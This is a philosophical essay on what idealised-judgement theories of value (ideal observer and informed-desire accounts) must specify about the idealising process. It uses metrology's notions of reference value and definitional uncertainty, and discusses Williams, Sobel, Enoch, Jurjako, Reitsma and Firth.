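# What idealised-judgement accounts of value must specify about the idealising process

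## Reference values and idealised judges

Idealised-judgement accounts of value are theories in metaethics, the study of what claims about value mean and what, if anything, makes them true. On these accounts, what is good, or good for a particular person, depends on how somebody would judge or choose under better conditions than usual, with more knowledge, fewer contradictions and more time to reflect. Examples include ideal observer theories of morality and informed-desire theories of well-being. Many defenders want to allow that a person can be wrong about what is worth having, without positing facts about value that exist apart from anyone's attitudes. Whether they can do both depends a good deal on what the better conditions are.

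### Error needs a standard

To call a judgement too high, too low or biased is to compare it with a reference value. A thermometer that shows 21 °C in a room at 19.5 °C reads 1.5 °C too high. Without the 19.5 °C for comparison, there would be no basis for calling the reading too high.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the standard dictionary of measurement science, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, defines a reference value as a value "used as a basis for comparison with values of quantities of the same kind". It defines *measurement error* as the measured value minus a reference value. Both definitions carry over to evaluation. A person's *present judgement* is the evaluation she makes now, with her current knowledge and inconsistencies. The *reference value* is the value we compare it with to say whether it is in error, and by how much. Bias is a series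 of errors in the same direction.

JCGM adds that a reference value can be a true value, which nobody knows, or a conventional value, which people know because they settled it themselves. A laboratory that calibrates a thermometer against a very good standard knows the thermometer's error relative to that standard, but not its error relative to the true temperature. JCGM warns against using "error" in both senses at once. The draft fourth edition of the dictionary, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), defines error and accuracy in terms of reference values in general and treats true values as a special case, to leave room for metrologists' different views of "true value". Somebody can therefore speak of error without believing in a true value, but she does need a reference value of some kind.

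Suppose a woman is thinking about a job abroad and rates the prospect at 80 out of 100. According to JCGM's entry on *quantity value*, a value is a number and a reference together, as in −5 °C or 0.152 kg. The "°C" ties the number to a scale that any competent laboratory can reproduce, but her 80 is not tied to any such scale. Laboratories have certified reference materials and stabilised lasers, but there is no certified sample of a good outcome. If a friend tells her that 80 is too high, she may fairly ask what he is comparing it with. If it is his own rating, that shows they disagree but gives no reason to think the error is hers. The average of other people's ratings would show only that she is unusual. Her own rating a year later would be one more present judgement, perhaps made in a bad week. The real goodness of the job, if there is such a thing, would provide a reference, but these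 theorists hoped not to assume an independent fact of that kind.

### The man who takes petrol for gin

The remaining candidate is her own judgement, once improved. The best-known case for taking it seriously comes from Williams's *Internal and External Reasons* (1981). A man who wants a gin and tonic believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Does he have a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it?

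Williams thinks it would be very odd to tell the man that he has a reason to drink petrol; it is more natural to say that he thinks he has a reason but doesn't. Yet if he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain his action in the same way as they would have if the bottle had held gin. One could therefore stipulate that he has a reason to drink. Williams declines to do so, because claims about a person's reasons concern his rationality as well as the explanation of his behaviour. He proposes instead that a desire gives no reason for an action if the desire depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to believe that the action would serve it. This rules out a reason to drink whichever desire we consider. The man wants to drink what is in the bottle only because he is wrong about what it contains. His desire for gin does not depend on that mistake, but petrol will not satisfy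 it.

It follows that people can be wrong about their own reasons in two directions. They can believe in a reason they do not have, and they can have one they know nothing about, because some fact has escaped them that would have moved them had they known it. (Williams limits the second possibility: the relevance of the unknown fact has to be fairly close, or one should say only that the person *would* have a reason if he knew.)

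The case is attractive for finding a reference value because a fact about what is in the bottle is enough to correct the drinker, without any appeal to the badness of drinking petrol. Once he learns what he is holding, he will put it down himself, and he will still like gin. His earlier judgement was a mistake by the standard of this later one.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, a defence of informed-desire theories of well-being, adds two examples of mistaken present judgements. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Another person would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to. The woman values the marriage too highly and the other person values pineapple too little, judged by the attitude each would have if better informed.

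These cases require more than the gin case does. As Sobel points out, the drinker is mistaken only about the means to an end that he keeps throughout. In the pineapple case, the experience seems to create a new desire, unless one insists that the person wanted pleasant tastes all along and merely did not know about this one. Williams himself allows improvement to go deeper than means. Somebody may favour a development because he has never properly imagined what it would be like, and lose the desire when he gets a more concrete sense of it. Imagination can also produce new desires. When this happens, unlike in the gin case, some of what the person wanted has changed along with what he knows, and one may wonder whether that change was a correction.

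Idealised-judgement accounts have another limit, which is that they can fault people only by standards that those people, or their improved selves, would accept. Williams discusses Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character from a line of soldiers, whose family insist that he has a reason to join the army although he hates everything about military life. If no deliberation starting from what Owen cares about would lead him to enlist, Williams thinks the family's claim is very probably false. He says the same of a man with no interest in getting what he needs. The man has no reason, in this sense, to pursue it if his indifference rests on no false belief and would survive deliberation, though Williams thinks people seldom know that these conditions hold.

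### From competent judges to full information

The idea is much older than Williams. John Stuart Mill, in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all who have experienced both decidedly prefer, apart from any feeling that they ought to. Henry Sidgwick, in a passage of *The Methods of Ethics* that Sobel quotes, suggested that if one explains "good" through desire at all, the good is what a person would desire if he thought it attainable and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. He added that the strength of the desire would be proportional to the desirability of the thing.

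Mill relies on actual people who have the right experience, and their judgements rank two pleasures. Sidgwick imagines a single desirer with foresight that no actual person has, and his account gives degrees of value. Most twentieth-century versions followed Sidgwick in using a hypothetical judge. Roderick Firth's judge was an observer who knows every non-moral fact and has no stake in the outcome. Richard Brandt asked which desires survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. Peter Railton asked what a person's fully informed self would want the actual person to want, and David Lewis asked what people would value under full imaginative acquaintance with the thing.

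In work on well-being, the common core of these views is called the full information account. It idealises what an actual person knows about the world and about what her options would be like to live through. The preferences of this better-informed person then determine what is good for the actual one. Usually only some of those preferences count, because a fully informed person may still choose to sacrifice herself for a cause, and few theorists want to conclude that the sacrifice must therefore have been good for her. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Richard Hare all defended or developed such views, and Sobel finds so broad a convergence striking. It is evidence that the idea has some basis. But the convergence is only on a general form, and Firth's observer, Brandt's exposed desirer and Railton's adviser differ enough to give different verdicts.

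### Tracking and fixing

All these formulas link value to an idealised response, but the link does not show which of the two explains the other. Two people can agree that something is good for a person if and only if she would want it after idealisation, and still disagree about whether it is good because she would want it or she would want it because it is good.

One theorist may hold that the informed person wants the thing because it is good, and that her information lets her notice this. On this *tracking reading*, the idealised response is good evidence of a fact about value that holds independently of it. Another may hold that the thing is good because the informed person would want it. On this *fixing reading*, there is no independent fact behind the response. Sobel draws the same distinction. He argues that what makes a theory of well-being subjective is the claim that the right sort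 of desire "grounds, not merely tracks" what is good for a person. A theorist who claims only that such desires and a person's good go together has not yet chosen between the two readings.

Suppose the idealised judge had responded differently to an option, with the option and its consequences unchanged. On the tracking reading, the option's value would be the same and the judge would be mistaken, while on the fixing reading the value would change with the response. Someone who accepts the tracking reading can therefore suspect even the best-informed judge of error. On the fixing reading, the result cannot be wrong once the process has a definite specification and someone has run it correctly.

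Authors do not always make clear which they mean, and readers can take Mill either way. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, reports Mill as holding that only the feelings and judgement of experienced, competent assessors can measure the quality and quantity of pleasure. Talk of measuring suggests that there is something to measure, which points to tracking. Sobel's account of the test sounds much more like fixing, because it says that what the acquainted person prefers for its own sake, moral considerations aside, is better for her no matter what other properties the two options have.

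Only the fixing reading is meant to do without an independent fact about value. On the tracking reading, that fact is the reference value, and the idealised judge is the best available instrument for measuring it. The tracking reading therefore doesn't help anyone who turned to these accounts because she doubted that such facts exist. But David Enoch has challenged defenders of the fixing reading to explain why anyone should idealise a response if there is no independent fact for it to get right.

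Metrology offers a rough precedent for the fixing reading. One example in JCGM's entry on quantity values is the hardness of a metal sample, 43.5 on the Rockwell C scale. A machine gets such a number by pressing a diamond cone into the metal under a set load and measuring how far it sinks. The metal's other properties don't depend on the test, but its Rockwell hardness is just the number that a correct run of the test produces. A procedure can therefore create a reference value. This works because people can run the test and because engineers have specified the load, the cone and the timing. A different load or tip gives a number on some other scale. No one has ever put a person through a process that gives them full information, so the reference value on the fixing reading is created by a procedure, like a conventional value, but is still unknown, as a true value is.

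### The chain and its blanks

An account on the fixing reading has the form of a chain:

present judge → idealising process → idealised judge → response → reference value

The *idealising process* is the set of changes, real or imagined, that turns the present judge into the *idealised judge*. (On a view like Firth's the idealised judge is an imagined observer and need not be an improved version of anyone in particular.) The *response* is the attitude of the idealised judge that the account reads off, such as a desire, an approval or a belief about value. Let P be the present judge, J(x) her present judgement of some option x, and I the idealising process. Then I(P) is the idealised judge, R(I(P), x) is that judge's response to x, and

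error(x) = J(x) − R(I(P), x).

If the woman with the job offer gives it 80 and her idealised self would give it 60, she is 20 points too high.

Subtracting the idealised judge's value from the present judge's may not give a meaningful error. Both numbers must be on the same scale, which is why JCGM's definition refers to quantities "of the same kind". An idealised judge who knows far more about what a life can contain may have a quite different idea of what deserves 100, in which case her 60 and the present judge's 80 are not meaningfully 20 points apart. Other versions of the account produce no numbers. ISO's draft notes that some properties can be meaningfully ordered but have no meaningful differences or ratios. If the idealised judge gives only a ranking, an error has a direction but no size. For example, the present judge might rank the job above staying at home, while the idealised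 judge ranks it below. If the judges only approve or disapprove, their responses can only match or differ. The size of an error would be meaningful under Sidgwick's formula, which uses proportional strengths of desire, but not under Mill's pairwise preferences alone.

The larger difficulty is that I and R are so far only letters. An author who wants a reference value out of the chain has to fill in at least seven blanks:

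1. The judge: whose idealised response counts?
2. The response: which of the idealised judge's attitudes does the account read off, and towards what?
3. The information: what does the idealised judge learn, and how vividly?
4. The consistency rule: when two of the judge's attitudes conflict, which one gives way?
5. The order: in what sequence do the steps come?
6. The end point: when does the process stop?
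7. The chooser: who decides that this process, and no other, is the right one?

Williams's drinker never has to face these questions. He is the judge, the response is his readiness to drink, and the only information he needs is what is in the bottle. His taste for gin conflicts with nothing else in the story. Because he learns only one fact, there is no order to specify, and the process ends once he learns it. He is also unlikely to object to the choice of procedure. The woman with the job offer is in a harder position, because she would have to learn what two different lives are like, in one order or another, and her ambitions already conflict. It is also not obvious who should tell her when she has thought about it enough.

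## Why idealise a judgement if there is no independent fact?

The woman with the job offer rates it at 80, and her idealised self would rate it at 60. On the fixing reading, the job has no independent worth that would make 60 more accurate than 80. Why, then, should 60 be the reference value, when 80 is also her response and the one she actually has? This question should be answered before the details of the idealising process are filled in, because a good reason for idealising should also help to say what sort of idealising to do.

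### The watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, compares idealising a response with looking after a watch. Watches can be wrong, so somebody who relies on one to tell the time has reason to check the battery, and perhaps to have the mechanism cleaned. These steps improve the watch because the time doesn't depend on what it shows. Now suppose that the time did depend on the watch, so that a reading of ten past four made it ten past four. Any reading would then be right, even if the battery were weak, and she would not have this reason to change the battery.

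Applied to value, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Normally, we improve a way of finding something out because the improved version is better at tracking a fact that does not depend on it.
2. On the fixing reading, facts about value do depend on the idealised response.
3. So a defender of the fixing reading cannot justify idealising by saying that the idealised judge is better at tracking value.
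4. She needs another justification, and it must not bring independent value facts back in.
5. The justifications in the literature fail, with one exception.

On the fixing reading, a thing's value is whatever a fully informed person would make of it. Enoch objects that nobody who holds this view has a good reason for choosing the informed person, though he does not claim that the view contradicts itself, and it is consistent. Sobel describes the result as a dilemma. Theorists who build value out of attitudes have a natural reason to use people's actual desires, but an account that counts all of them gives hopeless verdicts. Idealising the desires improves the verdicts, but the good reasons for idealising are available only on the tracking reading.

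### Results, practice and revision

One reply is that idealising is justified because it gives better verdicts. If every actual desire counts, then marrying the wrong man would be good for a woman who longs to marry him. Counting only informed desires avoids this result. Enoch agrees that idealising helps here and grants, for the sake of argument, that it gets every verdict right. But he thinks a theory needs further support, because in principle a great many theories could fit the same verdicts. A theorist who starts with actual desires and adds a condition wherever the results look wrong is only patching her theory. Other critics suspect that this patching shows she already has some idea of what is good for people, from a source other than their desires.

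Sobel has a good answer to the suspicion that theorists idealise to get the verdicts they want. A common complaint about full information accounts is that nobody could know much about what a fully informed person would want. Anyone hoping to secure particular verdicts would hardly pick a procedure whose results are so hard to predict. But this doesn't give the theorists a good reason to idealise.

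David Lewis looked for a reason to idealise in how people already justify claims about value. When we are unsure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we put more trust in the desires we form that way. We trust desires most in matters of taste, where we have usually tried the things in question. An idealised-judgement account takes this practice to its limit. Enoch accepts this description of the practice but thinks the best explanation of it is that people believe, perhaps falsely, that vivid acquaintance with an option helps them track independent facts about value. A defender of the fixing reading thinks this belief is false, so on her view the practice rests on a mistake and cannot support her theory.

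He illustrates the point with what he calls the Ideal Prophet Theory. He imagines a community of believers who settle certain questions by asking what an ideal prophet would say. They have reason to care about the prophet's qualities, because they think a better prophet would report God's will more faithfully. A philosopher who does not believe in God could keep the ideal prophet and say that his word makes the answers right. But she would have no reason to idealise him, since on her view there is no divine will for a better prophet to report more faithfully.

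The exception in step 5 is the theorist who openly proposes a revision. She says that ordinary talk about value is confused, perhaps because it does assume independent facts, and she offers a replacement that keeps as much of it as she can defend. She does not claim that people already mean what she proposes, so their mistaken beliefs don't count against her. Enoch concedes that his argument is no objection to her view. This is a large concession, because Sobel counts Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton among those who offered their accounts as revisions of this kind. But Enoch says only that she is in a better position, and that she too cannot justify idealising by saying that it tracks value better. She still has to explain why idealising is a part of the old practice worth keeping.

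### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel argues that Enoch missed the most obvious rationale for idealising. Suppose we want to find out which flavour of ice cream somebody likes best. We might have her clean her palate between samples and make sure she is about equally hungry each time. We might also vary the order, in case the toothpaste she used that morning spoils the first flavour, and run the test double-blind so that nobody influences her answer. Each precaution has a clear purpose, and none requires us to know beforehand which flavour she likes or ought to like. The test therefore seems to be a counterexample to the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's claim that we can choose between idealisations only by looking at the results they give.

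The precautions do help her get an independent fact right, namely what it is like for her to eat each flavour. This fact is about her experience and contains no evaluation. Sobel says the same about full information. The idealising process gives a person an accurate impression of what an option would be like as part of her life, and her desire then determines its value for her. In the watch analogy, there is a reason to change the battery because the watch gives her accurate information about the option, though not about its worth.

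Sobel argues that somebody who thinks desires create value has reason to care whether those desires rest on accurate information. For the subjectivist, a thing is good for a person because she wants it, so we have to know what she wants. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high school sweetheart, imagining a happy marriage, when the marriage would in fact be miserable. Her desire is for the marriage as she falsely imagines it and so, in a sense, not for the one she would get. If she would still want that marriage after learning what it is like, then she really does want it. On this view, the idea that desires create value is itself a reason to require accurate information, and the theorist needs no outside standard to justify the requirement.

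I think this answers the charge that information has no rationale on the fixing reading, but two points in the argument deserve some suspicion. 

A critic can challenge the phrase "in a sense". Sobel admits that the misinformed woman does want to marry this man in the ordinary sense. The critic can reply that the thought "what I want is good for me" was always about wanting in the ordinary sense, and that the stricter sense is introduced only because it gives better verdicts.

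The argument also screens out desires more easily than it supplies them. If the woman's desire is not really for this marriage, it gives the marriage no value. But the person who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it to screen out. For pineapple to count as good for him, the account has to give authority to a desire he does not have, and the point about misdirected desires does not establish that authority by itself.

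Sobel does argue for it, in reply to another of Enoch's claims. Enoch holds that the ideas behind these theories favour actual responses from the start. Railton, for instance, wanted a person's good to suit her and not be alien to her, and Enoch takes "her" to mean the person as she is, not an ideal adviser. Sobel replies that people seldom feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. If a visitor to a strange town asks the locals where to eat, it would be very odd for her to refuse their advice because she doesn't yet have the desires it might give her. Similarly, if butter pecan ice cream would delight somebody who has never tried it, then it suits him already. People do, however, feel alienated from some of the desires they actually have.

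Enoch was not satisfied, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that theorists who build value out of our responses rarely let all of our actual responses count. In his 2005 paper he had already asked two philosophers who do not idealise why some desires should count and others not. Donald Hubin counts only intrinsic desires, and Robert Noggle gives more weight to the desires that a person identifies with. One can also ask Sobel why the desires that fit their objects best should have the most authority. Sobel replies that a desire's fit with its object is a merit it has as a desire, whatever the desire is for. That is a respectable stopping point, but it will do little to persuade somebody who doesn't already think that desires create value.

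### Colours and jokes

A more recent defence, in the chapter *Response-dependence and the problem of idealization* from Jurjako's book on normative reasons (2024), tries to show that idealising makes sense in other areas where nobody needs an independent fact. Jurjako proposes that a fact is a reason for a person to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact, in conditions where she is rational. In his fairly thin sense of the word, a rational person avoids thoughts and actions that would defeat her own concerns, keeps reliable track of her surroundings and can reflect.

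Jurjako's model is colour. There is evidence that colours are not properties objects have on their own, although they look as if they are. Hues form a circle, whereas wavelengths of light lie along a line, and different mixtures of wavelengths can produce the same experience of colour (metamerism). Some philosophers still think that colours are objective, but Jurjako needs only the opposite view to be respectable. On that view, an object is red if it tends to produce a certain experience in people with normal vision under certain viewing conditions. A red car is still red under sodium lamps at night, even though it does not look red. The viewing conditions in the definition are an idealisation. They let us distinguish the colour the car looks from the colour it is, without assuming that the paint is red independently of how people experience it.

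Jurjako gives a more direct example, borrowed from the philosopher Crispin Wright, in which a listener laughs at a politician's reply to a heckler because it seems to play on an ambiguity in the question. If the listener misheard and the question wasn't ambiguous, the reply wasn't funny. Yet hardly anyone thinks that funniness exists apart from people's amusement. So people correct their responses even where they assume no independent facts, and Enoch cannot infer from correction alone that they assume such facts about value. Jurjako also uses this point against the Ideal Prophet. If all the believers said that their practice would make sense even without God, that would be some evidence that it did not depend on God.

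According to Jurjako, these cases all involve a distinction between appearance and reality. We idealise because we can be wrong and want to avoid error. This explains why an account needs *some* conditions, but not which ones. Suppose somebody defined a person's good as what she would choose after three glasses of wine. Her sober judgements could then be mistaken, and she could avoid the mistakes by drinking. Each set of conditions determines what counts as an error, so wanting to avoid error gives us no reason to choose one set over another.

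For colour, the reason to idealise is practical. Daylight is common, and it shows differences between things that sodium lamps hide. Choosing another light as standard would have made sorting objects less convenient, but probably nothing worse. Several critics doubt that so little is at stake with value. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, reports Attila Tanyi's objection that little changes when we revise our view of colours, whereas reasons that are no longer objective may stop being reasons at all. Yifan Sun adds that a revision ought to preserve whatever gave the practice its point. Jurjako answers that his account keeps normativity, because it explains reasons through rationality without trying to reduce rationality to something non-normative. He also expects that moral practice would survive the discovery that no reasons are independent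 of us, because the practice helps people live together, but he calls this a hunch and knows of no studies that test it.

The first answer faces a difficulty. If the notion of rationality already contains norms, part of the idealised response's authority comes from those norms, and their source needs explaining too. Values also differ from colours in a related way. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* (2014), argues that responding to something as morally desirable is not a response in the sense in which seeing a colour is, because a responsible agent appreciates values in the light of many moral considerations. While an optician can describe normal eyesight without taking a view on what colour a particular object is, it is much less clear that anyone can describe how to weigh considerations well without taking a view on how much each one matters.

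### Doing without the idealised judge

Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, criticises Jurjako by appealing to actual desires. He thinks the case of the man who mistakes petrol for gin gives us no reason to imagine an improved drinker. The man wants a gin and tonic, and drinking petrol is not a way of getting one. His actual desire, together with the facts about what would satisfy it, already settles that he shouldn't drink the petrol.

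Reitsma distinguishes what it is advisable for a person to do from how well he reasoned. Suppose a traveller in a hurry takes the shortest road, not knowing, through no fault of his own, that it is flooded. He has reasoned impeccably, but it would still have been advisable to take the longer road. On this view, idealising is part of how we try to find out what is advisable. People do this better when they are well informed and think clearly, but their clear thinking is not part of what makes the longer road better. Reitsma argues that Jurjako mistakenly built a method of discovery into the definition of a reason.

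He also warns that the idealised person may be a bad guide. Once the drinker has learned that a waiter might hand him petrol, he might be too frightened ever to order a drink in a bar again. It hardly follows that the real man, who is thirsty and has no such fear, has no reason to order a gin and tonic. Hubin had made the point with a case in which vivid awareness of some facts about number theory makes a person want to put pebbles in his navel. The awareness causes the desire through some quirk of his physiology, and the content of the facts plays no part. Any account that relies on information needs to exclude desires of this kind. Sobel's rationale can exclude this one, because number theory doesn't tell anyone what having pebbles in one's navel is like. The drinker's fear is harder to exclude, since it comes from a fact about the kind of thing he is choosing.

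Jurjako replies that the natural explanation of why the drinker has no reason to drink is that he would not want to if he knew what was in the glass. Reitsma's explanation is just as natural, and simpler. As long as the person is mistaken only about the means to something he wants anyway, the two views have the same implications, so the petrol case gives no grounds for choosing between them.

The two accounts differ over mistakes about ends. Suppose the woman with the job offer wants to live abroad for its own sake, but would lose the desire if she understood how lonely she would be. On Reitsma's view, a basic desire gives her reasons unless her other desires count against it. The view can fault her plan if loneliness would frustrate something else she wants, but it cannot discredit her desire merely because she poorly understands life abroad. A defender could say that she basically wants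 a life she would like, and that moving abroad is only a means to one. (Hubin makes a similar move when he treats her later disappointment as a sign that she never had the intrinsic desire.) But then we would have to ask how she would respond to each life once she knew it, in order to find out which one satisfies the desire. This would make the informed response that Reitsma removed from the definition part of the content of her desire. So actual desires can supply a reference value for judgements about means, but they can do so for judgements about ends only if we reintroduce something like idealisation.

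### Calm, consistency and impartiality

If Sobel is right, there is a reason to add one kind of information, about what the options would be like. He says that an idealisation that cannot provide an accurate forecast loses its rationale. In earlier work, he had doubted that one person could have accurate forecasts of all her possible lives. Most accounts, however, also require the judge to be calm and consistent, and the moral versions usually require impartiality.

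The aim of accuracy only partly supports requiring calm. A frightened passenger may imagine a flight as far worse than it would be, and calming her down would correct her forecast. But some moods do not make forecasts inaccurate. Suppose a man in low spirits turns down a party invitation because he correctly expects that he would not enjoy it in his present mood. In a better mood, he would enjoy the party and want to go. His forecast is accurate, so we cannot use accuracy alone to decide which of his moods to consult.

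The ice-cream test has a similar gap. Sobel requires the taster to be equally hungry when she tries each flavour, but he does not say how hungry. She might prefer chocolate on an empty stomach and lemon sorbet after a large dinner, with a perfectly accurate impression of the flavours both times. Somebody would have to decide how much she should have eaten before naming her favourite, and no fact about the flavours settles that.

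Information does even less to make preferences consistent. It removes contradictions that come from ignorance, as when a person wants two things and hasn't noticed that she cannot have both. Other conflicts can remain. Someone might know exactly what three jobs would be like and still prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Each preference would be for the jobs as they are, so Sobel's rationale would give no reason to correct any of them.

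Jurjako points out that a person who wants something, and also wants to avoid what she knows is necessary for getting it, cannot have everything she wants. She will typically want to revise one of these desires, or at least not act on it. This gives her a reason for consistency that she can recognise from her own point of view and that assumes no independent value, but it doesn't determine which desire she should revise or not act on. Jurjako would decide that by appeal to the deeper concerns that make up her identity, which raises Enoch's question to Noggle about why the desires she identifies with should count for more.

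Sobel also considers whether idealisation could be supported by the idea that an idealised judge is simply a more rational one. A Humean might say that the role of reason is to find out what is true, and that a desire formed on complete and accurate information is as much under reason's influence as a desire can be. A broader notion of rationality might also include consistency. But Sobel notes that this does not seem to be what most defenders had in mind, since Williams asked only that the agent have no false beliefs and Lewis only that he imagine accurately. He also mentions Hallvard Lillehammer's objection that "rational" is itself a normative word. A theorist who relies on it has not yet shown how value could come from non-normative facts about people and their desires.

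Accuracy gives us no reason to require impartiality. A mother may understand perfectly what a school place would mean to her own child and to a stranger's, and still want it for her own. That partiality is appropriate in judgements about her own good or her family's, and Sobel is writing only about well-being. A moral theorist who wants a judge with no stake in the outcome, like Firth's observer, needs a separate reason. She might say that part of what we mean by a *moral* judgement is that it is made from no particular person's point of view, but she would have to defend that as a claim about moral concepts.

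### Values that a test creates

The Rockwell test, which creates the hardness values it reports, shows how much a procedure can do without an independent fact. On the C scale, the machine presses its cone in with a small preliminary load, adds a much larger one for a few seconds and takes it off again. It then measures h, the lasting increase in depth, in millimetres. The hardness is

HRC = 100 − h / 0.002.

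A sample in which the cone has gone 0.113 mm deeper therefore has a hardness of 43.5.

Technicians regularly check these machines because a worn cone or a faulty load gives a wrong number, although the logic of the watch might suggest that nobody would have a reason to. The number that a correct run of the test would give does not depend on the state of any one machine. Enoch can accept this, since the technicians are still tracking a fact independent of the instrument in front of them. But the example shows that the fixing reading leaves plenty of room for error. Once somebody has specified the idealising process, the woman can be wrong about what it would lead her to say, and she has a reason to think harder about it.

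All this depends on a full specification. If a hardness standard did not specify how long to hold the load, two laboratories could both follow it and get different results. Metal goes on yielding slightly under pressure, so a longer hold leaves a deeper mark and a lower number. One laboratory might hold the load for two seconds and get 43.7, while another holds it for six and gets 43.3. A more precise gauge would not help, because the standard does not determine which number is the hardness. JCGM's vocabulary of metrology calls this *definitional uncertainty*, the part of a measurement's uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity. It is the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity, and only a more detailed definition can lower it.

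An idealised-judgement account that requires "full information and calm reflection" is incomplete in the same way as the standard that omitted the time. If one way of meeting the description would bring the woman to 55 and another to 65, the description gives no reason to prefer either number. The ten-point difference would arise because the account has not yet specified which idealised self it means, not because we don't know what her idealised self thinks.

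Engineers solve this by choosing a time and writing it down. They may have good reasons for the choice, such as speed or repeatability, but another committee could have chosen a different time without being wrong. Similarly, no one asks which of the several hardness scales gives the true hardness of steel. Engineers don't need to worry about this because a hardness number isn't a claim about what anyone should value, so a buyer who doesn't care about Rockwell hardness, or who prefers another scale, makes no mistake.

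A theorist who calls the woman's 80 too high means that the woman has a reason to think again, not just that her figure differs from the output of some procedure. If the theorist fixed the missing details by convention, as the engineers do, she would have an exact reference value, but the woman could fairly ask why that convention should matter to her. Sobel's rationale answers this question for the part of the process that shows the woman what the job would be like, since she presumably wants to choose between the real jobs and not imaginary ones. The theorist still needs an answer for the parts that settle the woman's mood or decide which of her conflicting wishes gives way. Some theorists look for one in the woman's own attitudes, by letting her decide which process has authority over her.

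## Whose response counts, and to which situation

Before the woman with the job offer can compare her 80 with an idealised response, a theorist has to tell her whose response it is. It might be her own, after a good deal of information and reflection, or that of an imagined observer who has never met her. The theorist also has to say which attitude counts, because a judge can want a thing, approve of it or believe that it is good for her, and she can have one of these attitudes without the others. Idealising a person also changes her situation, so it matters whether the judge is responding to her own improved situation or to the woman's current one.

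### Firth's observer

Roderick Firth's 1952 article "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer" gives the best-known description of an impartial judge. Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. His observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. If the account is to explain value through psychological facts, it must be possible to understand each of these conditions without first making any value judgements.

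Omniscience meets this test because Firth limits it to non-ethical facts. If the observer also knew ethical facts, Firth would be explaining rightness by the reaction of someone who already knows what is right. The limit assumes that we can separate ethical facts from non-ethical ones. It is a non-ethical fact that a remark caused pain, but people disagree about whether it is also a non-ethical fact that the remark was cruel. Firth could leave out the cruelty and let the observer react to the pain and the speaker's intention. An omnipercipient observer can imagine all these facts at once, as vividly as if he were perceiving them. No human being can do this, but it is a psychological power that we can describe without evaluating anything.

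Firth defined disinterestedness in logical terms. An interest is particular if nobody can describe its object without a proper name or a word like "me". The disinterested observer has no particular interests, and the dispassionate observer has no particular emotions, such as jealousy or personal hatred. He may still have general ones, like a fondness for kindness wherever it occurs. These definitions contain no value words, but they admit some objectionable judges, since a preference for tall people over short ones, whoever they are, is not a particular interest. To exclude a judge with that preference, Firth would need to call height irrelevant, which is a value judgement, or hope that normal people don't have it.

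A value-free definition of a condition doesn't explain why the condition belongs on the list. Firth looked at how people try to settle ethical questions in practice and whom they trust to judge them. But people disagree about this too. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate, because passion supplies a motive for action and keeps ethical decisions within human reach. Campbell (2018) describes a spectator who is informed, rational and benevolent, but otherwise minimal. Being benevolent means wanting others to do well, so a theorist who adds benevolence already needs some idea of what doing well is.

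Consistency is harmless if it means only that the observer reacts the same way to acts alike in every non-ethical respect. It then excludes very little, since real acts are never exactly alike. If it means that he must react the same way to acts alike in *relevant* respects, somebody has to decide which respects are relevant.

Most of the observer's reactions depend on the requirement that the observer be "otherwise normal". An observer could know that an act causes pain without disapproving of it, so the disapproval has to come from dispositions that the observer shares with normal people. If "normal" means statistically normal, these are the dispositions most people have. That definition is value-free, but if most people enjoyed seeing strangers humiliated, the observer would enjoy it too. A theorist could exclude the cruel observer by using "normal" to mean healthy or decent, but that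 requires a value judgement.

In a 1955 exchange with Firth, Richard Brandt raised the related objection that two people could meet all the conditions and still react differently to the same act because their upbringings had given them different sympathies. Firth can answer that his definition concerns how *any* ideal observer would react, so an act is right or wrong only if all of them would react the same way. If some would approve and others would disapprove, the act is neither. This keeps the theory coherent, but the number of acts that are right or wrong then depends on how far imaginary people would agree. Firth could also add conditions until the remaining observers agreed, but he would need a reason for those conditions apart from the agreement they produce.

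Brandt kept the idea. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he described a judge who is vividly imaginative, impartial and calm, and who needs full information only about the things he is comparing, which is much less than omniscience. But this judge is also "otherwise normal", so the problem of different upbringings remains.

### Keeping the judge the same person

An observer with no stake in the outcome seems suited to judging a theft, but less suited to judging whether a job would be good for a particular woman. He might approve of her taking the job because her work would benefit thousands of strangers. Even if he considered only her, his reaction would depend on what normal people like, and she may be unusual. The response of an idealised version of the woman is a better standard, as long as idealising her doesn't change her too much.

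Some of a person's psychology must stay the same when she is idealised. In *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, Tubert (2016) points out that someone who enjoys Russian novels may have a reason to read *War and Peace* that someone who dislikes novels lacks. Similarly, Michael Smith, who defends an account of reasons based on a fully rational self, allows that a wine bar may attract someone who prefers wine but give a beer drinker no reason to go. If idealising gave everyone the same tastes, these differences would disappear. Yet a theorist cannot hold every desire fixed, because the man in Williams's example would then still want to drink the petrol.

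Tubert notes that Smith gives no rule for deciding which desires to hold fixed, and she suggests one based on how a desire arises. A motivated desire rests on another desire through reasoning, as when somebody wants to take the number 5 bus because she wants to go to the beach. An unmotivated desire does not; she may just have woken up wanting to be at the beach. On Tubert's proposal, a person has a reason to do something if and only if a version of her who deliberates soundly would advise her to do it in her circumstances. Those circumstances include what she is capable of doing and her unmotivated desires, while her motivated desires are open to correction.

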